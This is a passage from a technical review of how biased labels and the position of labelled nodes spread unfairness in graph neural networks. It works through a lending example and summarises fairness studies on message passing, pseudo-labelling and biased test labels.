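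The calculation assumes that both groups have the same h and standard deviation, that everyone has exactly d neighbours, and that neighbours' hours are independent once their sex is known. In real graphs, neighbours tend to be alike in other ways too, which makes their features correlated and the factor smaller. The calculation also leaves out the client's own hours. Including them, as a GCN does, raises the factor in this example to 2.1.

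Here is the factor for other values:

| Own-group share of neighbours (h) | 3 neighbours | 10 neighbours | 30 neighbours | 100 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| 0.95 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 4.9 | 9.0 |

When d is less than 1/(2h − 1)², the factor is below 1 and averaging makes group membership harder to detect. This happens with fewer than three neighbours at h = 0.8 and fewer than 25 at h = 0.6. If h is below 0.5, the difference between the means changes sign, but a model can use the reversed difference equally well. With h = 0.2 and ten neighbours, the separation again grows by a factor of 1.9.

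The same arithmetic explains why graph convolution is useful. In *Graph Convolution for Semi-Supervised Classification*, Baranwal, Fountoulakis and Jagannath (2021) derived both effects for the classes a model is supposed to predict. They proved that averaging can make two classes separable by a straight boundary that are not separable this way in the raw features, as long as the graph is not too sparse and edges within a class are clearly more common than edges between classes. They also warn that averaging can do harm when the edges are noisy and the features are already informative.

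How much averaging helps predict the label or the group depends on the homophily of each. In the Pokec samples, about 72% of edges join users with the same label and 95% join users from the same region. If the classes were equal in size and the regions were too, 2h − 1, where h is the share of edges joining similar users, would be about 0.44 for the label and 0.9 for region. One round of averaging would then strengthen the region signal about twice as much as the label signal.

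### Evidence that message passing amplifies bias

In *BeMap*, Lin, Kang and colleagues (2023) used Pokec-z, one of the two Pokec samples, to test whether message passing makes group membership easier to predict. They trained a two-layer MLP and a two-layer GCN to predict users' labels, leaving the sensitive attribute out of the features. They then froze each network's first layer and trained a logistic regression to predict the sensitive attribute from that layer's output.

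With the MLP's output, the logistic regression assigned every user to the majority group, even minority users whose neighbours all belonged to the minority too. With the GCN's output, it was much more accurate for users whose neighbours mostly belonged to the minority. This fits the averaging calculation. The MLP's output may still have contained some group information, because a classifier can default to the majority when the signal is weak.

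Lin and colleagues also split each representation into a fair part and a biased part, and prove that message passing pulls the biased parts towards the centre of their group. This shrinks the average squared distance to the centre, multiplying it by the average of 1/d. They count tighter groups as more bias, but the proof assumes fixed centres and a random graph where edges don't depend on group membership. In such a graph, h would be about 0.5 for two equal groups, so averaging would bring their centres almost together and make group membership harder to infer from the representations.

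Jiang and colleagues take both effects into account in *FMP* (2022), the main theoretical source for the claim that message passing amplifies bias. They prove that one round of GCN-style averaging increases bias if

(shrinkage of the difference between group means)² × (number of nodes averaged) > 1

where the number of nodes is the expected number for whichever group has fewer connections. For two equal groups this is roughly (2h − 1)²d > 1, which is the separation factor squared. With h = 0.8 and d = 10, the left-hand side is 3.6.

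The theorem assumes a random graph with independent edges and normally distributed features with the same covariance in both groups. Its measure of bias is an upper bound on how much a node's features reveal about its group (their mutual information). The condition for message passing to make bias worse holds only when sensitive homophily is high enough, so Jiang and colleagues present the result partly as a correction to the common belief that message passing always does so. The condition is easier to meet in dense graphs, in larger graphs of the same density, and when the groups are of similar size.

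They also compared an MLP with four GNNs on real data. GAT learns how much weight to give each neighbour, SGC is a GCN without step 3, and APPNP runs an MLP first and then averages its outputs over the graph. These are the statistical parity gaps in percentage points, averaged over five runs:

| Graph | MLP | GCN | GAT | SGC | APPNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 1.6 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
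| Pokec-n | 1.5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| NBA | 22.4 | 23.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 | 26.5 |

On Pokec, every GNN had a larger gap than the MLP, but some of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The GCN's standard deviation on Pokec-z, for example, was 2.4 points. On NBA, where sensitive homophily is lower, the results were mixed, and GAT's standard deviation was 16 points.

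The gap also varies widely between papers. Lin and colleagues report a GCN gap of 8.9 points on Pokec-z and 4.0 on NBA, compared with 3.3 and 23.7 here. Both teams used two-layer networks and put half of the nodes in the training set, so the reason for the difference is not obvious. An evaluator should therefore run the MLP and the GNN in the same pipeline instead of taking either figure from a published table.

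Lin and colleagues' remedy provides some evidence about the cause. They sample each node's neighbours so that the two groups are equally represented where possible, which brings h close to 0.5. On Pokec-z, this cut the GCN's gap from 8.9 points to 0.7 and its accuracy from 70.6% to 68.9%, but on NBA the gap hardly changed.

Later papers often repeat the amplification claim as background, which does not count as independent confirmation. *Chasing Fairness in Graphs* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2023), the published version of *FMP*, attributes the claim to earlier work by Dai and Wang and lists a method and experiments as its own contributions. *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (2026) also uses the claim to motivate a new method.

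### Where bias enters the predictions

Group information in a representation does not have to affect the predictions, because the output layer may give it no weight. Kariotakis and Konar therefore study the predictions directly in *FairProp*, published in October 2026. For two classes, they prove that

gap in average scores ≤ 0.35 × (‖W‖ × δ + 2s)

Here δ is the distance between the group means of the final representations, ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which the output layer can stretch a distance, and s is the larger of the two groups' spreads after that layer. So bias can come from a difference between the group means or from the spread within the groups.

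Two groups with the same average log-odds can have different average scores if log-odds vary more within one group, because softmax is not linear. Suppose every man has log-odds of 2, while half of the women have log-odds of 0 and half have 4. Both groups average 2, but the men's average score is 0.88 and the women's is 0.74.

This result is compatible with Jiang and colleagues' finding that a smaller spread makes bias worse, because the two results concern different quantities. A smaller spread makes two groups with different means easier to tell apart, but it also leaves softmax less room to turn equal means into unequal scores.

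FairProp modifies APPNP, whose averaging step is

H_new = (1 − γ) × S × H_old + γ × H_MLP

where S averages over neighbours, H_MLP is the output of the MLP, and γ sets how strongly each node holds on to that output. After every such step, FairProp shifts all representations in a group by the same amount so that the group means coincide. Kariotakis and Konar report these averages over 20 runs:

| Graph | Parity gap, APPNP | Parity gap, FairProp | Accuracy, APPNP | Accuracy, FairProp |
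|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 3.5 | 0.4 | 80.9% | 80.8% |
| Recidivism | 18.4 | 3.5 | 67.1% | 66.8% |
| Pokec-z | 5.2 | 0.7 | 67.6% | 67.2% |
| Pokec-n | 6.6 | 0.2 | 67.7% | 67.3% |

Equalising the means removed most of the gap on all four graphs and lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points. This suggests that the difference between group means was the main source of the gap in these models. A gap of 3.5 points remained on Recidivism, so equal means do not guarantee equal approval rates.

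The method has drawbacks for a lender. It requires every client's sex to make predictions. It also targets statistical parity, so it would push the groups' rates of positive predictions closer together even if the reference labels differed between the groups.

These experiments all measure group information or parity gaps after training on one set of labels, so their link to label bias is an inference. A GNN that can more easily identify group membership should also more easily learn a rule that treats the groups differently.

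Even so, a clearer group signal would not amplify label bias by itself. In the lender's example, a model given everyone's sex would still pass on at most the original 40 points in its scores. The bias can exceed that only if something exaggerates the scores, as a cut-off can.

### When predictions become labels

Self-training applies a cut-off during training. As *Label-Enhanced Graph Neural Network for Semi-supervised Node Classification* (2022) describes it, the method first trains a GNN on the labelled nodes. It then adds the unlabelled nodes with the most confident predictions to the training set, using those predictions as "pseudo-labels", and trains again. Some versions accept every prediction above a fixed confidence, and others accept predictions on which several GNNs agree.

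Suppose 1,200 creditworthy women who never applied live near the unfair office. The detailed model scores each of them 0.2, so it predicts refusal with 80% confidence. If the lender accepts pseudo-labels at 80% confidence, all 1,200 enter the training set as refusals. The recorded approval rate among creditworthy women near that office then falls from 10 in 50 to 10 in 1,250. A model that fits the new training set will score them about 0.01.

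Requiring 90% confidence would keep these women out of the training set, but it could introduce selection bias. If 1,200 women near the office are not creditworthy, they would still enter the set as refusals. The retrained model would then tend to refuse women from that area whose features leave their creditworthiness in doubt, because its training set would contain so few approved women from there.

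Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, studied how pseudo-labels affect different groups, using images and text instead of graphs. They compared three classifiers, trained on a small labelled set, on that set plus unlabelled data, and on the whole dataset with correct labels. For each group they calculated

benefit ratio = (accuracy with unlabelled data − accuracy with few labels) ÷ (accuracy with all labels − accuracy with few labels)

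A ratio of 1 means the unlabelled data helped as much as labelling everything would have. A negative ratio means the unlabelled data left the group worse off.

Their theorem gives an upper limit on a group's error after this kind of training. The main term is the first model's error on that group multiplied by the unlabelled share of the data. If the lender's first model misclassifies 10% of men and 30% of women, and 96% of clients are unlabelled, that term is 9.6% for men and 28.8% for women. The other terms depend on the amount of data and the uncertainty in the pseudo-labels. A higher upper limit for women does not prove that they will end up with more errors, but the experiments mostly followed this pattern, with larger benefits for groups the first model already classified well.

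Zhu, Luo and Liu ran one experiment on Jigsaw, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not. With 400 labelled comments, the benefit ratio for non-toxic comments was 29% when they mentioned white people, −8% when they mentioned Black people and −14% when they mentioned Latino people. A negative ratio means that the classifier wrongly flagged more harmless comments than before. The ratio's standard deviation across eight combinations of race and toxicity was 19 points. It fell to 15 after the researchers balanced the labelled and unlabelled data, and to 8 when they also doubled the number of labels. But individual ratios were unstable. Balancing alone moved the ratio for non-toxic comments that mentioned white people from 29% to −7%.

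The study treats the original labels as correct, so the inequality comes from the first model's errors. Biased labels would give a group more of those errors, so the same feedback is plausible for the lender, but the study did not test this.

Graph researchers recognise the problem but don't measure it by demographic group. *Constructing Structured Decision Sources for Consensus-Based Pseudo-Label Learning* (2026) points out that a GNN can reinforce an early error by training on it, and that message passing may then carry the error to other nodes. *Where LLM Annotators Fail* (2026) starts from labels written by a language model and adjusts the required confidence for each cluster of nodes. That could work for errors that come from one office, if the lender knows where labels are unreliable.

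Average accuracy can hide such feedback. *Distribution Consistency based Self-Training for Graph Neural Networks with Sparse Labels* (2024) reports that self-training raised a GCN's accuracy on the Citeseer citation network from 65.0% to 66.7% with 2% of nodes labelled. It also warns that adding confident predictions makes training overemphasise easy nodes. If creditworthy women are the hard cases, a lender's average accuracy could rise while results for those women get worse.

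### When neighbours outvote a biased label

Message passing can also protect against wrong labels. *NoisyGL* (2024) notes that a node's neighbours may pull its prediction back towards the majority label. In a GCN, this happens because the shared weights give similar predictions to clients with similar averaged features. If those clients' recorded labels conflict, predicting the majority label gives a lower loss.

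How well this works depends on who the other clients are. Suppose a creditworthy woman's prediction follows the majority of 11 labelled, creditworthy clients with similar averages, and treat their errors as independent. The lender's files contain the same 40 wrong refusals in every row:

| Where the 11 clients come from | Chance that each label is wrong | Chance that most are wrong |
|---|---|---|
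| All creditworthy applicants | 20% | 1% |
| Creditworthy women at any office | 40% | 25% |
| Creditworthy women at the unfair office | 80% | 99% |

The majority almost always corrects a biased label in the first row and almost never does in the last. The middle row shows that sensitive homophily makes this correction less reliable even when the errors are spread over all offices, because the women's labels are wrong more often than the men's. With labels for only 4% of clients, most of the 11 would be people elsewhere in the graph whose neighbourhoods give the network similar inputs, rather than direct neighbours.

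Extra neighbours therefore help the network to recognise creditworthy clients, because they cancel out more of the individual variation. But they can also make sex easier to infer, and so separate the vote among women further from the vote among men.

Kumar and Hemachandra (2025), in *EDN*, provide some evidence that label errors are more harmful when linked nodes tend to be mislabeled together. To create such errors, they picked edges at random and used them to corrupt the labels at both ends. In one variant, a node's label changed if any of its edges was picked. In another, it changed only if at least half of them were picked. In a third, each picked edge changed the label in turn, sometimes back to the correct one.

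They tested five GNN architectures and eight methods designed to resist label noise, using two citation networks and a graph of Amazon products. They matched the overall share of wrong labels, from 5% to 50%, so that only the pattern of errors differed. Two of the three noise variants reduced accuracy more than standard random noise did.

The errors in this experiment do not depend on group membership, so they are not label bias. The experiment also changed more than clustering, because a node's risk of a wrong label depended on its number of neighbours. In the variant where one picked edge is enough to corrupt a node, picking 10% of edges corrupts 19% of nodes with two neighbours and 88% of nodes with 20. Some of the extra damage may therefore come from which nodes had wrong labels rather than how close together they were.

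## How the choice and position of labelled nodes changes the spread

A biased label does more damage in some parts of a graph than in others. Take six creditworthy clients. A is a hub with edges to B, C and D. A chain runs from D to E and then to F, at the edge of the graph. The lender has labels for A and F only. Label propagation then gives the other four these scores:

| Wrongly refused | B | C | D | E | Average |
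|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, the hub | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| F, at the edge | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.75 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, wrongly refusing A a loan means that B, C and D are refused too, while wrongly refusing F affects only E. A has more influence because every random walk from B or C ends at A. If B and C also had labels, only D and E would be left to predict, and a wrong label at A would do no more harm in total than one at F. A hub's effect therefore depends on which other nodes have labels.

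Bias inside one community works differently. Suppose the 100 creditworthy women who applied belong to two communities of 50, and walks from creditworthy women who never applied end only at creditworthy applicants in their own community. The 40 wrong refusals then have the same effect as they did with the unfair office. If they are spread evenly between the communities, they don't lead the lender to refuse any of the creditworthy women who never applied, but if all 40 are in one community, the creditworthy women there who never applied score 0.2 and the lender refuses them.

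But clustering can also limit the damage. If 60 wrong refusals are spread evenly, everyone scores 0.4 and nobody gets a loan. If 50 are in one community and 10 are in the other, the scores are 0 in the first and 0.8 in the second, so half of the women still get a loan.

### A score for closeness to labelled nodes

Han, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Label Position Bias in Graph Neural Networks*, define a Label Proximity Score (LPS) that measures how close a node is to all the labelled nodes together:

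LPS of client i = sum over labelled clients j of P(i, j)

P = [I − (1 − α)Ã]⁻¹ = I + (1 − α)Ã + (1 − α)²Ã² + …

I is the identity matrix. The entry of Ã for nodes i and j is 1/√(d_i d_j) if an edge joins them and 0 otherwise, where d_i and d_j are the numbers of neighbours of i and j. Each successive term in the sum covers routes one step longer, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how heavily the score discounts long routes.

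For the six clients, α = 0.5 gives:

| Client | Proximity to A | Proximity to F | LPS | Edges to nearest labelled client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 1 |
| C | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 1 |
| D | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 1 |
| E | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 1 |

The edge between E and F, for example, contributes 0.5 × 1/√2, or 0.35, and longer routes that go back and forth raise the total to 0.44. All four clients are one edge from a labelled client, so the shortest distance does not distinguish them. E has the highest LPS because half of its edges lead to F, and F has no other neighbours.

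The LPS does not depend on whether the labels are correct, so a high score helps a client if the nearby labels are correct and exposes it to bias if they are not. An evaluator who knows which labels are biased can split the score into the share from those labels and the share from the rest. If A's label is the biased one, it accounts for 98% of B's score but only 15% of E's.

### Accuracy falls with distance

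Han and colleagues tested the score on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, three citation networks in which nodes are papers and labels are subjects. They labelled 5 or 20 papers per class, or 60% of all papers. Twenty per class is about 5% of Cora and 4% of CiteSeer, close to the lender's 4%, but only 0.3% of PubMed. They then sorted the test papers into up to seven groups by LPS, degree (the number of neighbours) or distance to the nearest labelled paper, and compared accuracy between groups.

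Predictions were usually more accurate for papers with a higher LPS. The pattern was strongest for label propagation, which doesn't use node features. It was weaker when 60% of papers were labelled and every test paper was within two edges of a labelled paper.

The table shows how far a group's accuracy was from overall accuracy, on average and in percentage points, with larger groups counting for more:

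| Model and graph | Grouped by LPS | Grouped by degree | Grouped by distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label propagation, Cora | 10.8 | 8.9 | 5.6 |
| Label propagation, CiteSeer | 22.8 | 12.0 | 5.1 |
| GCN, Cora | 4.9 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| GCN, CiteSeer | 2.3 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| APPNP, Cora | 5.0 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| APPNP, CiteSeer | 3.4 | 5.0 | 3.2 |

Han and colleagues conclude that the LPS tracks accuracy more consistently than degree or distance does. These figures support this conclusion for label propagation, but on CiteSeer both GNNs show larger accuracy differences between degree groups than between LPS groups. Both findings can hold because the figures don't reflect the order of the groups. Accuracy could rise steadily with LPS and vary more, but less regularly, with degree.

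Later findings on degree also conflict. *Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses* (2025) reports lower accuracy for low-degree nodes on Cora and CiteSeer, even in models built to withstand an attack that adds misleading edges. *Exploring Topological Bias in Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks* (2025) finds that degree predicts accuracy poorly in graphs with several types of node. The paper's own measure, HLID, predicted it better at every share of labelled nodes tested. As in the citation networks, the differences shrank as that share grew.

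Many nodes are too far from any labelled node for message passing to connect them. According to *Normalize Then Propagate* (2025), the label signal in a two-layer GNN involves only 61.4% of nodes in a standard split of Cora and 32.8% in CiteSeer. The features of the remaining nodes do not affect the training loss. A biased label can still affect predictions for these nodes through the model's shared weights, even though they are not near it.

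Ma, Deng and Mei (2021), in *Subgroup Generalization and Fairness of Graph Neural Networks*, give a theoretical reason to expect worse predictions far from the labels. They compare nodes by their features after averaging over neighbours, and define a group's distance from the labelled nodes as

distance of group = largest value, over its members, of the distance to the nearest labelled node

Their upper limit on a group's error rises with this distance. The theorem assumes, among other things, that nodes with similar averaged features have similar chances of each label. A biased office could break that assumption, because two women with the same averaged features could get different recorded labels depending on where they applied.

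Ma and colleagues labelled 20 random nodes per class, split the test nodes into five equal groups by distance, and averaged the results over 40 trials. Accuracy fell with distance for GCN, GAT, SGC and APPNP on all three citation networks, except for APPNP on Cora. Grouping the test nodes by the number of edges to the nearest labelled node gave a similar trend. Grouping them by centrality, such as degree or PageRank (a score that is higher for nodes with important neighbours), mostly gave no clear trend.

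Even the MLP became less accurate with distance from the labelled nodes. Ma and colleagues suspected that this was because nearby papers have similar features, so they added random noise to every paper's features. The trend then disappeared for the MLP on Cora and PubMed and weakened on CiteSeer, but remained for the GNNs. If a lender's model does worse for women far from any labelled client, message passing may not be the cause. Training an MLP on the same labels would help show whether it is.

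### Central labelled nodes favour their own class

Ma and colleagues also tested what happens when one class has the most central labelled nodes. They kept 20 labelled nodes per class but chose one class to be dominant. For that class, they drew 15 nodes from the most central 10% and five from the rest. For every other class, they drew 15 from the least central 10% and five from the rest. They ran this test with four measures of centrality: degree, PageRank, closeness (how near a node is to all others) and betweenness (how many shortest paths run through it).

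The experiment compared each class's false positive rate, the share of nodes from other classes that the model wrongly assigned to it, with its rate after uniform selection. The dominant class's rate rose significantly more in the GNNs than in the MLP. This held in almost all settings when each class was made dominant in turn on all three graphs.

Their explanation is that averaging brings more test nodes close to the central labelled nodes, and the model then tends to give those test nodes the same label. A GNN could therefore refuse too many creditworthy clients if the lender's refused applicants were hubs and its approved ones were not, even with every recorded label correct. The experiment does not show how much of the effect comes from the hubs alone, because the other classes' labels moved to the edge of the graph at the same time.

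### Sampling methods and group size

*Towards Quantifying Sampling Bias in Network Inference* (Espín-Noboa, Wagner and colleagues, 2018) compared ten ways of choosing labelled nodes. It used 11 generated networks, each with 2,000 nodes split equally between two classes, and label homophily ranged from 0 to 1 across them. New nodes in these networks tend to link to well-connected ones, which creates hubs. The relational Bayes classifier used no features and was trained on the edges between labelled nodes.

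Correct labels can teach a classifier the wrong pattern. In one example, a network has seven edges, only two of which join nodes of the same colour. If the labelled sample contains both of these edges, the classifier learns that neighbours share a colour and gives an unlabelled node the wrong one. With a sample that includes one edge between different colours, it colours the node correctly.

They scored the results by AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When nodes mostly linked to the other class, eight of the ten methods needed labels for only 5% of nodes. When 90% of edges joined nodes of the same class, the choice mattered much more:

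- **Highest degree first** gave an AUC of 1 with 5% of nodes labelled.
- **Random nodes** gave about 0.6 with 5% labelled, though the score rose quickly with more labels.
- **Snowball sampling**, which takes a node, then its neighbours, then theirs, also gave about 0.6. It tends to stay within the class where it started.
- **Lowest degree first** needed at least 40% of nodes, because low-degree nodes rarely link to one another and so leave the classifier few edges to learn from.

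Hubs are thus the best nodes to label when the labels are correct. If the labels are biased, labelling hubs can spread the errors to the most people, as with client A. Bhaila and colleagues also found their largest gap when they labelled the best-connected nodes.

The 2018 study also used a Facebook network of 701 people at Caltech to predict gender. With 30% of people labelled at random, the classifier misclassified 85% of the minority gender and 16% of the majority. It therefore predicted the majority gender for about 85% of each group and hardly distinguished between them. Edges in this network join people of the same gender barely more often than chance would, so the uneven errors come mainly from the sizes of the groups rather than the positions of the labels.

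In *Explaining classification performance and bias via network structure and sampling technique*, Espín-Noboa, Karimi and colleagues (2021) compared four sampling methods on 330 generated networks in which the minority made up 10%, 30% or 50% of nodes. With homophily of 0.8, the average AUC was 0.85 for equal groups but 0.67 when the minority made up 10%. With homophily of 0.2, it was about 0.97 whatever the group sizes. In homophilous networks with unequal groups, the errors usually fell on the minority but sometimes on the majority, and they varied widely between runs.

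The follow-up also qualifies the 2018 result. When the researchers replaced relational Bayes with a logistic regression that uses the identity of each node's neighbours, the collapse with small labelled samples disappeared. Part of the penalty for homophily therefore comes from relational Bayes, which has to estimate the pattern of edges from very few examples.

In both studies, the class being predicted is also the group, so they can show that a classifier makes more errors on one class but not, for example, that it treats creditworthy women worse than creditworthy men.

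Sampling by degree can also change how many people from each group get labels. *Minority representation and fairness in network ranking* (2025) describes earlier research in which homophily left the majority over- or under-represented among the best-connected nodes. Both uniform and degree-based sampling can reach a very small group inefficiently. *Attribute network models, stochastic approximation, and network sampling and ranking algorithms* (2023) constructs a case in which this happens because a rare minority links mainly within itself, and sampling by PageRank or short random walks reaches that minority more efficiently.

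### Choosing nodes that differ from their neighbours

People who label data may prefer unusual cases. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Debiased Graph Neural Networks with Agnostic Label Selection Bias*, give the example of a researcher who labels interdisciplinary papers because they are more interesting. To imitate this, they calculated for each paper

r = neighbours with a different label ÷ all neighbours

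and compared it with the average over all papers. In the most biased setting, a paper at or above the average had a selection probability of 0.9, and one below it had 0.1. They labelled 20 papers per class and hid the test papers during training. These are the accuracies over ten runs, first with random selection and then in the most biased setting:

| Graph | GCN | GAT | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 79.1% → 74.2% | 81.0% → 75.8% | 53.0% → 50.9% |
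| CiteSeer | 70.8% → 55.5% | 72.2% → 64.8% | 54.4% → 38.9% |
| PubMed | 78.5% → 72.5% | 77.1% → 70.7% | 69.1% → 63.8% |

On CiteSeer, the drop that Fan and colleagues present as evidence that selection bias harms GNNs also appeared in the MLP, which uses no edges. The MLP lost 15.5 points and the GCN lost 15.2. The papers with mixed neighbourhoods probably have unusual features too, so this selection can hurt a model's performance even if the model ignores the graph.

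The rule becomes riskier when the recorded labels are biased, because a wrong label can make a node differ from its neighbours. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong, every wrongly labelled node is above the average, and every correctly labelled one is below it. The most biased setting would then select a set with half its labels wrong. But if the errors came from one office and its clients were linked, their labels would match their neighbours' labels, and the rule would tend to leave those clients out. An evaluator who uses this rule should therefore calculate r from the reference labels.

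### Separating position from label bias

Espín-Noboa, Ma, Han, Fan and their colleagues all treated the recorded labels as correct, so their results do not show how far a biased label spreads. The results do show that even correct labels produce uneven errors when the labelled nodes are in unrepresentative parts of the graph.

The transferred gap separates the effect of label bias from the effect of node placement if both runs use the same labelled nodes. Suppose women's labels are badly placed, so that a model trained on reference labels has a gap of 7 points. Training on the recorded labels for the same nodes gives a gap of 15 points, so label bias accounts for 8. If the reference labels came from a different, well-placed set of nodes and gave a gap of 2 points, the evaluator would wrongly attribute 13 points to label bias.

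A biased label on a hub spreads further than one at the edge of the graph, so a result from a fixed set of labelled nodes still depends on their positions and applies only to that set. An evaluator needs to test several sets to learn how much the result varies.

### What to report

An evaluation should state how the labelled nodes were chosen. For each group, it should also report the share of nodes with labels, the degree of labelled and unlabelled nodes, and the distance from unlabelled nodes to the nearest labelled one.

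The share of labelled nodes alone can mislead. *On the Origins of Sampling Bias* (2025) distinguishes samples that are too small from samples that represent some groups disproportionately. A labelled set can avoid both faults and still be badly placed. Here is an invented example in which the lender has labelled 4% of each sex, and 80% of every client's neighbours are of the client's own sex:

| Figure | Women | Men |
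|---|---|---|
| Clients in the graph | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Labelled clients | 200 (4%) | 200 (4%) |
| Average degree, labelled clients | 6 | 18 |
| Average degree, unlabelled clients | 10 | 10 |
| Unlabelled clients one edge from a labelled client | 30% | 48% |

The last row follows from the others if labelled clients' edges are spread at random within each sex. Unlabelled women are less likely than unlabelled men to have a labelled neighbour because the labelled women have few edges. For the same reason, only 57% of unlabelled women's labelled neighbours are women, whereas 92% of unlabelled men's labelled neighbours are men.

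Now suppose officers wrongly refused 40% of creditworthy women and no creditworthy men, regardless of degree. Then 23% of the creditworthy labelled neighbours of unlabelled women have a wrong label, compared with 3% for unlabelled men. If the labelled women were the hubs instead, those figures would be 37% and 17%. The difference between the sexes is 20 percentage points in both cases, but the same number of biased labels reaches more people of both sexes when women are the hubs.

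The average distance to a labelled client leaves out clients with no path to one, so they need a separate count. When the labelled share is high, almost everyone is one or two edges from a label, so distance hardly distinguishes between people. Ma and colleagues found this on a large citation network with about 60% of nodes labelled, where accuracy fell only in the most distant groups. In such a graph, the average LPS by group is more informative.

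## Which labels to score the predictions against

If the test labels contain the same bias as the training labels, a model can spread that bias and still get a perfect score. Suppose the lender tests three models on 100 men and 100 women. Each group has 50 creditworthy members, but the records list 20 of the creditworthy women as refused.

| Model | Accuracy, recorded labels | Accuracy, reference labels | Equal opportunity gap, recorded | Equal opportunity gap, reference | Statistical parity gap |
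|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the recorded labels | 100% | 90% | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Corrects 10 of the 20 wrong refusals | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Is right about everyone | 90% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Scoring against the recorded labels reverses the accuracy ranking. The model that is right about everyone comes last, because each wrongly refused woman it approves counts as an error. The equal opportunity gap is the same for all three models, because it covers only people whose test label is "approve". That excludes the 20 wrongly refused women, and all three models approve everyone who remains.

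### How much of the gap disappears

A real model never sees the test labels, so it won't reproduce them exactly. How much of the gap disappears depends on whether the model refuses the same women as the officers did. If the officers wrongly refused a share e of creditworthy women, then

share of creditworthy women approved = (1 − e) × share approved among those with a recorded approval + e × share approved among those wrongly refused

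The three models below approve every creditworthy man but differ in which women they refuse. As before, 25 of the 50 creditworthy women applied at the unfair office, which refused 20 of those 25. An evaluator who has only the recorded labels can calculate the first of the two shares on the right but not the second.

| Creditworthy women the model refuses | Equal opportunity gap, recorded | Equal opportunity gap, reference |
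|---|---|---|
| The 20 whom the officers refused | 0 | 0.40 |
| All 25 near the unfair office | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 20 at random | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The recorded labels give the right answer only in the last row, where the model's refusals are unrelated to the officers'. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, prove a general version of this for errors that run in one direction. Whenever a model is less likely to find a group's mislabelled positives than its correctly labelled ones, scoring against the recorded labels overstates how well the model finds that group's positives. They expect this to be the usual case.

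Biased predictions are especially likely to match biased test labels, and so count as correct, when the biased labels are close together in the graph. The model then tends to predict refusal for people near those labels, and test nodes in the same area are likely to have biased labels too.

### What the statistical parity gap can show

The copying model has a statistical parity gap of 0.2 whichever labels the evaluator chooses, because the calculation doesn't use test labels. But the gap doesn't show what causes the difference in approval rates. If only 30 of the 100 women were creditworthy, a model that was right about everyone would also have a gap of 0.2. A model could even have a gap of zero while refusing every creditworthy woman, if it approved only the 50 creditworthy men and the 50 women who are not creditworthy.

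The transferred gap avoids much of the first problem because a true difference between the groups affects both models it compares. It does not solve the second problem, so the lender still needs reference labels for some of the test clients to find out whether the right women got loans.

### Pupils with two sets of labels

Few real datasets contain both biased labels and a better standard, but SchoolPerformance does. For each of 856 pupils, it records a person's guess at whether the pupil would pass an exam and whether the pupil did pass. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) used it in *ABCFair* to compare ten methods for making classifiers fairer. They trained every model on the guesses and scored the predictions against each set of labels.

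Fairer predictions were less accurate when scored against the guesses, which is the familiar trade-off, but more accurate when scored against the actual results. The methods that handled the trade-off better on the guesses did worse on the actual results, so an evaluator with only these biased labels would have picked the wrong methods.

Daphne Lenders and Toon Calders introduced the dataset in *Real-life performance of fairness interventions* (2023). They started from existing records of pupils' exam grades and recruited people online to supply the biased labels. Each participant saw eight pupils, with eight facts about each, then ranked them and guessed their grades. Some participants first saw material suggesting that boys do worse at school. Lenders (2024), in *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination*, gives the counts behind these figures, which use the labels derived from the rankings:

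| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 428 | 428 |
| Passed the exam | 84% | 81% |
| Guessed to pass | 76% | 58% |
| Guessed to pass, among those who passed | 85% | 70% |
| Guessed to pass, among those who failed | 25% | 9% |

The gap in pass rates between girls and boys is 3.5 points in the actual results and 17.8 points in participants' guesses, so label bias added about 14 points. The errors run in both directions, since participants also mistook a fail for a pass more often with girls than with boys.

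The reversal probably occurs partly because the true pass rates of boys and girls are nearly equal, so a method that pushes the predicted rates together also pushes them towards the true ones. If the true rates had been far apart, the same push could have lowered accuracy on both sets of labels.

Lenders also tested four fairness methods on the data, with less encouraging results. Two of them, massaging (which relabels selected training examples) and exponentiated gradient reduction (which reweights errors during training), narrowed the gap between boys and girls but made predictions of the actual results less accurate. Lenders calls this "window dressing", but also describes the model without any fairness method as the least accurate, which is not fully consistent. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that every method that narrows a gap also identifies the right people.

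The dataset has no edges, so neither study shows how bias spreads between nodes. The dataset is also small, and the actual results contain some bias. Lenders notes that some pupils may have been able to afford private lessons. A wrong guess is also not always a sign of prejudice, since eight facts give little information to base a guess on.

### A biased test set can err in either direction

Biased test labels can also make a gap look too large. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, studied models that mark which pixels of an image belong to an object. They used 30,000 images of faces, in which the correct areas were known. In a share of the women's images they shrank the marked area, and they left the men's unchanged. They then measured how well the models' output overlapped with the biased and the clean labels:

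| Share of women's labels shrunk | Gap between men and women, biased labels | Gap, clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.4 points | 5.5 points |
| 75% | 10.0 points | 17.0 points |

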